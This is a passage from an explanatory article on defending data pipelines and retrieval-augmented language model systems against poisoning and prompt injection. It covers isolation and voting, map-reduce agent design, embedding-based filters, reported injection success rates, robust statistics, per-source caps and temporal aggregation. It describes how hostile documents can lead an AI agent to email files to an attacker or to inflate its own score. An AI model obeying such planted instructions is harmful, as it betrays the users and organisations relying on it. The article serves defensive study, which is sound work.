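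The theorem also requires the checker's false alarms between honest answers to become rarer as documents are added. The false-alarm rate must be below 6.25% with eight honest documents and below 0.63% with 80. The checker Shen and colleagues used is about 91% accurate on a standard test. That figure covers other errors as well as false alarms, but it gives little reason to think the condition holds for large collections.

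Xiang and colleagues ignore search rank because they assume an attacker can manipulate it, but Shen and colleagues argue that search engines have spent two decades making high ranks hard to fake. For larger collections, Shen and colleagues' software draws 20 random pairs from 50 documents, with each document 10% less likely to be drawn than the one ranked above it. The top document appears in nearly four of the 20 pairs on average, while the bottom one has about a 2% chance of appearing in any. With the Mistral model, accuracy on news questions was 72% both when there was no attack and when the bottom document was hostile, but 54% when the top document was hostile.

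Two defences from 2026 compare documents by their embeddings or internal states, the lists of numbers with which a model represents text. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) forms every subset of a chosen size from the retrieved documents, finds the smallest region that contains more than half of the subsets, and averages the documents in the subset at its centre. The paper proves a limit on how far hostile documents can move that centre, provided that more than half of the subsets contain no hostile documents. Ten documents form 45 pairs, of which 28 are clean if two documents are hostile, but only 21, less than half, if three are. On one set of search questions with 20% of the documents poisoned, accuracy was 71% and the attack succeeded 1% of the time. The limit applies to the embedding rather than to the answer, and the method is designed to counter false text rather than hostile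 instructions.

Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, measure how each document changes the internal state of a separate model and keep the documents closest to the geometric median of those changes. They prove that the filter removes every poisoned document if most documents are honest and the poisoned ones produce clearly different changes. They acknowledge that some false documents will not. A pipeline cannot confirm from unlabelled documents that this condition holds, so the proof is weaker in practice than a guarantee based on counting votes.

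### The map-reduce pattern

Some pipelines also act on what they read, for instance by sending an email. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends a version of isolation named after map-reduce, a standard way to split up large computations. In the "map" step, a separate model call with no access to tools processes each document. The "reduce" step combines the outputs, using either ordinary code that tolerates bad inputs or a model that receives only outputs in a safe form, such as numbers.

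One example is an assistant that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. If one model reads all the files, a hostile file could make it send other files to the attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model call reads each file and returns only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. At worst, a hostile file would be mistaken for an invoice, which its author could also have achieved by writing a fake one.

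This limits the kinds of harm a document can do, but not always the amount. In another of their examples, a model scores each job applicant's résumé separately. A hostile résumé can't lower anyone else's score, but it can make the model score it 10 out of 10 and put it at the top of the list. Taking a median can't help because each applicant has only one résumé. Robust aggregation works only when several documents, preferably from different sources, provide evidence about the same quantity.

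A shopping assistant that summarises reviews with this restricted output needs a fixed list of categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use", and will miss anything not on the list. If the résumé pipeline gives the top few résumés back to a model for a written summary, hostile instructions in them can work again.

### Training models to ignore embedded instructions

Developers also train models not to follow instructions that appear inside documents. The model can still read several documents together, and it fails less often on average. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues write that such methods provide some protection but no guarantees.

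Published rates vary greatly with the setting. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card, the report that accompanies a new model, gave these figures for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Setting | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
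| Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |

Newer models appear to resist prompt injection better. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) put the failure rate of GPT-5.6 Sol at about 0.05% for direct attacks. The rate was higher for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content, as attacks on a document pipeline do. In September, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

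Even a low success rate matters when attackers can keep trying. At 0.05%, about 1,400 independent attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attackers broke 12 well-known defences, fully or substantially, by adapting to them. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a check in ordinary code did not fail.

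Training and isolation work well together. Suppose a model resists 95% of hostile documents, and five of the 101 reviews are hostile. If the model reads the reviews together and each hostile one has an independent chance of succeeding, at least one would succeed in about 23% of runs, and it could then control the score. With isolation, the median would stay at 6 even if all five succeeded.

### What isolation gives up

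Some questions need facts from more than one document. If one page names a woman's employer and another gives the employer's address, neither page alone shows where she works. A model given each page separately would answer "I don't know" every time. Xiang and colleagues leave such questions to future work and suggest splitting them into simpler ones. Each simpler question would then need enough clean documents to outweigh the poisoned ones, and an error in one could make the final answer wrong.

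Isolation also requires more computation, but the increase is smaller than the number of calls because each call processes only one document. With ten passages, RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as an undefended pipeline. Much of the extra work comes from repeating the instructions. For 101 documents of 1,000 tokens each and 200 tokens of instructions, separate calls process about 20% more input than one joint call. For the same number of 100-token reviews with 500 tokens of instructions, they process nearly six times as much.

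No combining rule helps when hostile documents outnumber the useful honest ones, which can happen well before half of the retrieved documents are hostile. If only two of ten retrieved pages contain the answer and the other honest pages don't address the question, three hostile pages can outvote them. A large collection gives little protection, as with a rare backdoor trigger, because six hostile pages among a million can take six of the ten search results for a rarely asked question.

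## What must the rest of the pipeline do for a guarantee to hold?

A proof about a median, a trimmed fit or a vote covers only one step of a pipeline. It assumes that at most k of the records entering that step are bad, and it bounds their effect on the step's output. Earlier steps can turn one bad record into hundreds, and later steps can turn a small error into a wrong decision.

### Filling gaps and rescaling

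Suppose a column should hold 1,000 values, but 550 are missing and the other 450 are all close to 17. The pipeline fills the gaps with the average of the known values, then takes the median of the whole column. The median alone could withstand almost 500 bad values. An attacker changes one known value to a million, which raises the average to about 2,239. The pipeline writes that average into all 550 gaps, so it becomes the median as well. The theorem about the median is still true, but the median step received 551 bad values instead of one. Filling the gaps with the median of the known values would have kept the final median close to 17.

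But median filling isn't always safer. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that it did worse than mean filling in every comparison they ran in *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*. They attribute this to yes-or-no columns. If a column has 51 yeses and 49 noes, an attacker who hides three yeses flips the median to no, so the software fills every gap with no. The mean only falls from 0.51 to 0.495.

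One program searches for the missing values, wrong labels or omitted records that do most harm to a complete pipeline, including its cleaning steps. Hiding less than 10% of the values in one column was enough to lower accuracy noticeably with most cleaning methods. The program also broke a guarantee that prediction intervals would contain the true value 95% of the time. With gaps in about a fifth of the training data, coverage fell to 91.7% for the standard method and 89% for a version designed for missing values. That version assumes that gaps don't depend on the outcome, given the other columns, and the attack violated this assumption.

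Rescaling causes a similar problem. Many pipelines convert each value to a z-score by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and some discard values with scores above 2.5. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) gives an example with five length measurements, all close to 6.3 except one recorded as 63.1 instead of 6.31. The error inflates the mean and standard deviation so much that its score is only 1.79. With five records, no score can be higher than that, however large the error. In a large dataset, planted records that share one extreme value all score below 2.5 once they make up 14% of the data.

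Robust scores use the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is scaled here to 1.4826 times the median distance from the median. The wrong length has a robust score of 1,277.5. The next table shows both kinds of score for the nine numbers from earlier, after an attacker has replaced the 12 with 1,000.

| Value | Ordinary score, clean data | Ordinary score, after the attack | Robust score, after the attack |
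|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | −0.96 | −0.34 | −1.35 |
| 18 | 0.32 | −0.33 | 0 |
| 22 | 1.60 | −0.32 | 1.35 |
| 1,000 | – | 2.67 | 331 |

Ordinary rescaling squeezes the honest values into a range of about 0.02, which a later step may treat as no variation at all. It also changes every record. In the earlier ridge-penalised logistic regression example with λ = 0.01, one bad record among 100,000 could shift the coefficients by at most 0.002. If that record enters a mean used to rescale all the others, k is effectively 100,000 and the limit rises to 200, far more than the length of any coefficient vector the method can return. Partition voting loses its certificate in the same way if the pipeline rescales the data before dividing them into shards. Engineers can avoid both problems by rescaling with constants fixed in advance or calculated from trusted records. For partition voting, they can also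 rescale each shard separately.

Robust scores reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Robust normality transformation and outlier detection in diverse distributions* (2025) warns against relying on them too heavily, because contamination biases the median and the MAD too. If 10% of the records are extreme outliers, half on each side, the MAD of otherwise normal data is about 13% too large.

### Tuning the robust step

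Cross-validation on poisoned records can choose a harmful λ even for a robust method. Shin and Park repeat a warning from earlier work that a breakdown guarantee means little unless the tuning is also robust. Kepplinger and Wei propose a remedy for cases where the best fit follows honest records in one fold and outliers in another. Their software keeps up to 40 candidate fits for each λ, on the full data and on each fold, then scores each full-data fit using only the fold fits that most resemble it. This made the choice of λ depend much less on how the software split the data.

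There is less theory about fitting and tuning together than about fitting alone. *Robust and Resistant Regularized Covariance Matrices* (2023) reports that estimates tuned by a median-based form of cross-validation did not break down at 28.6% contamination. The paper conjectures that their breakdown point is close to one half but leaves the proof open.

### Records with one bad entry

Guarantees that count records assume that most records are entirely clean. A pipeline that joins columns from several suppliers may not meet this assumption. Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2026), in *Cellwise Outliers*, calculate the share of records with at least one bad entry when each entry is bad independently with probability ε. With d columns it is

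1 − (1 − ε)ᵈ.

If each entry is corrupted independently with probability ε = 5%, on average 51% of records with 14 columns contain at least one bad entry, as do 97% of records with 70 columns. An attacker can spoil more records than chance would by spreading the bad entries over different records. In a table with 20 columns, corrupting 5% of the entries in each column is then enough to spoil every record.

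Hubert and her co-authors also prove that the usual robust methods can't avoid this problem. If rotating the data rotates an estimate of the centre in the same way, the estimate's breakdown point for bad entries is at most about 1/d. Taking the median of each column separately avoids this limit but ignores the relations between columns.

Newer methods flag individual entries instead of whole records. One of them, cellMCD, estimates the averages and covariances of the columns while flagging entries that don't fit, and keeps the rest of each record. A penalty for each flagged entry limits how much it discards, and by default it must keep at least 75% of the entries in each column. It therefore can't help if one supplier has falsified an entire column.

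### From an estimate to a decision

If 10% of the records are planted, the median of normally distributed data can be off by up to 0.14 standard deviations. Suppose a pipeline rejects a batch of goods when the median measurement exceeds 50, and the standard deviation is 10, so the median can be off by up to 1.4. A reported median of 51 could come from a clean median of 49.6, so the attacker may have caused the rejection even though the estimator's error stayed within the guaranteed limit. A safe rule rejects the batch only if the median is above 51.4 and accepts it only if the median is below 48.6, with an extra margin for sampling error. It sends cases in between to a person or collects more data.

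Arithmetic after the robust step can also magnify the error. For example, a pipeline might divide a median of 1.0 by a median of 0.2, which gives 5 on clean data. An attacker who can move each median by 0.14 can push that ratio anywhere from 2.5 to 19. The decision depends on the final number, so an engineer has to carry the error limit through every later calculation.

### Counting sources instead of records

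k is usually a guess about how many records an attacker can plant. Wang and Feizi (2023) point out in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* that this guess often has no firm basis, because someone who posts pages for a scraper can always post more, and one person can pose as many users. Counting sources instead of records gives a better limit if sources are harder to create.

Suppose 2,000 honest accounts have each written five reviews, and an attacker with 20 accounts writes 300 reviews from each. The attacker's 6,000 reviews make up 37.5% of the total. If the pipeline accepts at most five reviews per account, the attacker contributes 100 of 10,100, or about 1%. A certificate that covers 5m poisoned records then also covers m hostile accounts, because each account can add at most five records.

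Partition voting can use the same idea without a cap. If the software assigns records to shards by hashing the account instead of the record, all of an account's records go to the same shard. A vote of 141 to 60 among 201 networks then withstands the addition of 40 hostile accounts, however many records each one writes.

This protection depends on reliable identities. With 222 accounts, the attacker in the example would supply 10% of the accepted reviews, and with 2,000 accounts they would supply half. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) notes that getting malicious data into a system can be as easy as creating a new user account. How well a cap per account works therefore depends on the checks on who may open one, such as proof of purchase or a verified phone number.

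Control of a source can also change. ServiceNow's *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning* describes an attack in which someone buys web domains whose pages are listed in a training set and replaces their content. A site that was trustworthy when the list was made may therefore serve poisoned data when a crawler returns. Sources that seem separate can share a weakness, as with industrial sensors from one manufacturer, in which case the manufacturer should be counted as the source.

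Capping the number of records from each source can discard useful data even when every source is clean. If a large hospital contributes 50,000 patient records and a small clinic contributes 50, a cap of 50 discards 49,950 of the hospital's records. Raising the cap keeps more data but lets a hostile source do more harm.

### One contaminated table, many analyses

A table with a low contamination fraction overall can still have a high one in some of its groups. Suppose an attacker planted 5,000 of a table's million records, or 0.5%, and a pipeline computes a separate median for each of many customer groups. The attacker puts all 5,000 records in the same group. The shifts below assume that the honest values are normally distributed and that the attacker adds records.

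| Size of the group, including planted records | Contamination in the group | Largest shift of its median, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 (whole table) | 0.5% | 0.006 |
| 100,000 | 5% | 0.066 |
| 50,000 | 10% | 0.14 |
| 20,000 | 25% | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 50% | No limit |

In the last row, the group is 1% of the table, and the attacker can set its median to any value. The median for the whole table hardly moves, so a check on overall quality would not detect the attack. If the pipeline can tolerate a shift of at most 0.14 and must allow for 5,000 planted records, it should not publish a median for any group with fewer than 50,000 records.

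If each record belongs to only one group, planted records that make up 0.5% of the table can break the medians of groups that together hold at most 1% of it, because breaking a median takes half of the group's records. But automated pipelines often divide the same table separately by region, age and occupation, so each planted record can help break a group in every division. A thousand analyses of the same contaminated table can also agree because they share the same error, so their agreement is weak evidence that the result is right.

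Concentrated errors harm trained models too. Zhu and colleagues' program searches for vulnerable groups, and the errors it introduced did far more damage than random errors at the same rate. In one experiment on census data, it changed up to 10% of the labels to make a model less fair. Zhu and colleagues measured unfairness as the gap between two groups in the share of positive cases the model recognised. A model trained directly on the altered data had a gap of 0.22. Reweighing, a standard correction that gives some records more weight to make treatment more equal, widened the gap to 0.49.

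### Models that keep learning

Many pipelines retrain on new data every day or month, so an attacker can spread an attack over time. Wang and Feizi measure an attack by its timing instead of the number of records. Its earliness is how long before the end of data collection it began, and its duration is the time between its first and last planted records. The attacker may add or remove any number of records but can't backdate them.

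The temporal aggregation defence trains a new model each month on the latest data and takes a vote among the most recent models. Suppose 24 models vote, each trained on a single month of data. If an attack began in the last eight months, the 16 older models are clean. If those 16 vote 13 to 3 for "politics" over "world news", the eight newer models can raise the "world news" total to at most 11, so "politics" still wins. This holds however many records the attacker planted in those eight months.

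The certificate for duration is similar, except that the attack may have happened at any time. If each model learns from n months of data, an attack lasting t months can affect t + n − 1 models. A six-month attack can affect six models if each learns from one month of data, and 17 if each learns from a year.

Wang and Feizi tested this on 191,939 news headlines from 2012 to 2017, which a model had to sort into 41 categories. A model trained only on the latest month was 54% accurate. With 24 monthly models, they could certify a sizable share of the test headlines against attacks that had begun up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that had lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Accuracy on clean data fell only slightly. The defence added little extra training because the pipeline trains just one new model a month.

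With 24 monthly models, no vote can guarantee protection against an attack that began more than 12 months ago, because the attacker then controls more than half of the models. A longer history would help, but old data can be misleading. Training on the latest 12 months instead of only the latest month reduced accuracy on world news from 59% to 26%, though it raised accuracy on college news from 42% to 57%. As with voting over shards, the certificates don't cover poison in the pretrained model that all the voters share.

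An attacker can also watch how a model responds and choose the next planted record accordingly. This helps against a support vector machine, for example, because a record that the model already classifies correctly and outside the margin has zero loss and doesn't affect the coefficients. An attacker who knows the current coefficients can always choose a record that does affect them, instead of wasting some records as a blind attacker would.

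Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, derived certificates against this kind of attacker. Their model updates after every record, and each record is bad with a fixed probability ε. Let ℓ(θ) be the harm done when the coefficients are θ, and let θ′ be the coefficients after the next update. For any function V, define

C = the largest possible value of ℓ(θ) + E[V(θ′)] − V(θ),

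where E is the average over the next record and the maximum covers every θ and every permitted planted record. The harm at each step is then at most C + V(θ) − E[V(θ′)]. Over many steps the V terms cancel, apart from the first and last, so the long-run average harm is at most C. This holds for any attack strategy. The choice of V affects only how tight the limit is, and the software searches among quadratic functions for the one that gives the smallest C.

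Bose and colleagues calculated such limits for averages, with random noise as the defence, and for linear classifiers, with a ridge penalty. In both cases they also had to restrict the values of the planted records. On image tasks with 1% to 5% contamination, none of the attacks they tried exceeded the certified limit on harm. They chose the penalty strength using related tasks, such as telling fours from nines, then applied it to telling ones from sevens. A poor choice left the classifier vulnerable. They left neural networks to future work.

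The certificates of Bose and colleagues tolerate a long attack, but they fail if the attacker can flood the stream and raise the share of bad records above ε. Temporal aggregation tolerates such flooding, provided the attack doesn't go on for too long.

### Correct records that look wrong

Filtering can remove the only accurate information about a small group. Suppose 9,700 records come from a majority whose values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 300 come from a minority with mean 4 and the same spread. A filter that drops every value more than 2.5 from zero removes about 120 majority records (1.2%) and about 280 minority records (93%). The remaining 20 minority records average about 2.1, so an estimate of the minority mean would be too low by almost two standard deviations, even though nobody had attacked the data.

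Rousseeuw and Hubert describe real data on the temperature and brightness of 47 stars in a cluster. Most of the stars follow a rising line, but four giant stars are cool and very bright. Ordinary least squares gives a falling line because the giants tilt it. Least trimmed squares recovers the rising line and gives the giants large residuals. This line fits most of the stars better, but the four giants are correct observations of a different kind of star. Rousseeuw and Hubert stress that flagging them should be the start of an investigation. An unattended pipeline that deletes flagged records would report that the cluster contains no giants.

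One remedy is to keep flagged records in a separate file and count them by group. In the example with 10,000 records, removal rates of 93% in one group and 1.2% in the other would be an obvious warning. Methods that flag single entries also lose less data, since one strange measurement doesn't remove the rest of a person's record. *Robust normality transformation and outlier detection in diverse distributions* suggests relaxing the cutoff after a first robust fit, so that good records can return.

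Filtering each group around its own median would keep almost all of the 300 minority records, but it makes the small group easier to attack. Three hundred planted records, only 3% of the table, would be enough to control its median. The pipeline also needs group labels that the attacker can't falsify. Software can't tell a genuine group of 300 from a planted one by the values alone, so any rule that protects unusual groups will sometimes protect an attacker's records. Information about where the records came from can help distinguish them.

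### Official guidance

Government guidance deals mainly with the origin and handling of data. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and Britain recommend that organisations use authoritative sources where possible and log the path of data through a system. They also recommend recording every change in a signed ledger that nobody can edit afterwards, checking a dataset before accepting it, and verifying and validating a model again whenever new data or user feedback enters it. They suggest requiring suppliers to certify that their data and models contain no known compromised data.

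These measures make it much harder to replace records after collection. They do less against someone who submits false records through the normal route, because a signature shows who supplied a record and whether it has changed since, but not whether it was true. The agencies make the same point about content credentials, which are signed details of a file's origin and edits. Still, a reliable log provides the account names and dates needed for per-source caps and temporal aggregation.

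The agencies briefly distinguish testing from proof. For the stage at which an organisation checks a model, they list adversarial testing and, separately, formal verification (proving that a system has a stated property) "when appropriate and possible". An organisation that judged a proof impractical could follow this advice with tests alone.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary taxonomy of attacks and defences written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It describes the limitations of common defences, and treats theoretical limits on robustness and the evaluation of defences as separate problems. In slides published by NIST, Vassilev went further and said that AI algorithms have no information-theoretic security guarantees, meaning guarantees that hold whatever computing power an attacker has. Certificates against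 k planted records do hold against unlimited computing power, but only if the attacker plants no more than k. The taxonomy doesn't recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the use, so the operator of a pipeline must decide how large a k to plan for.
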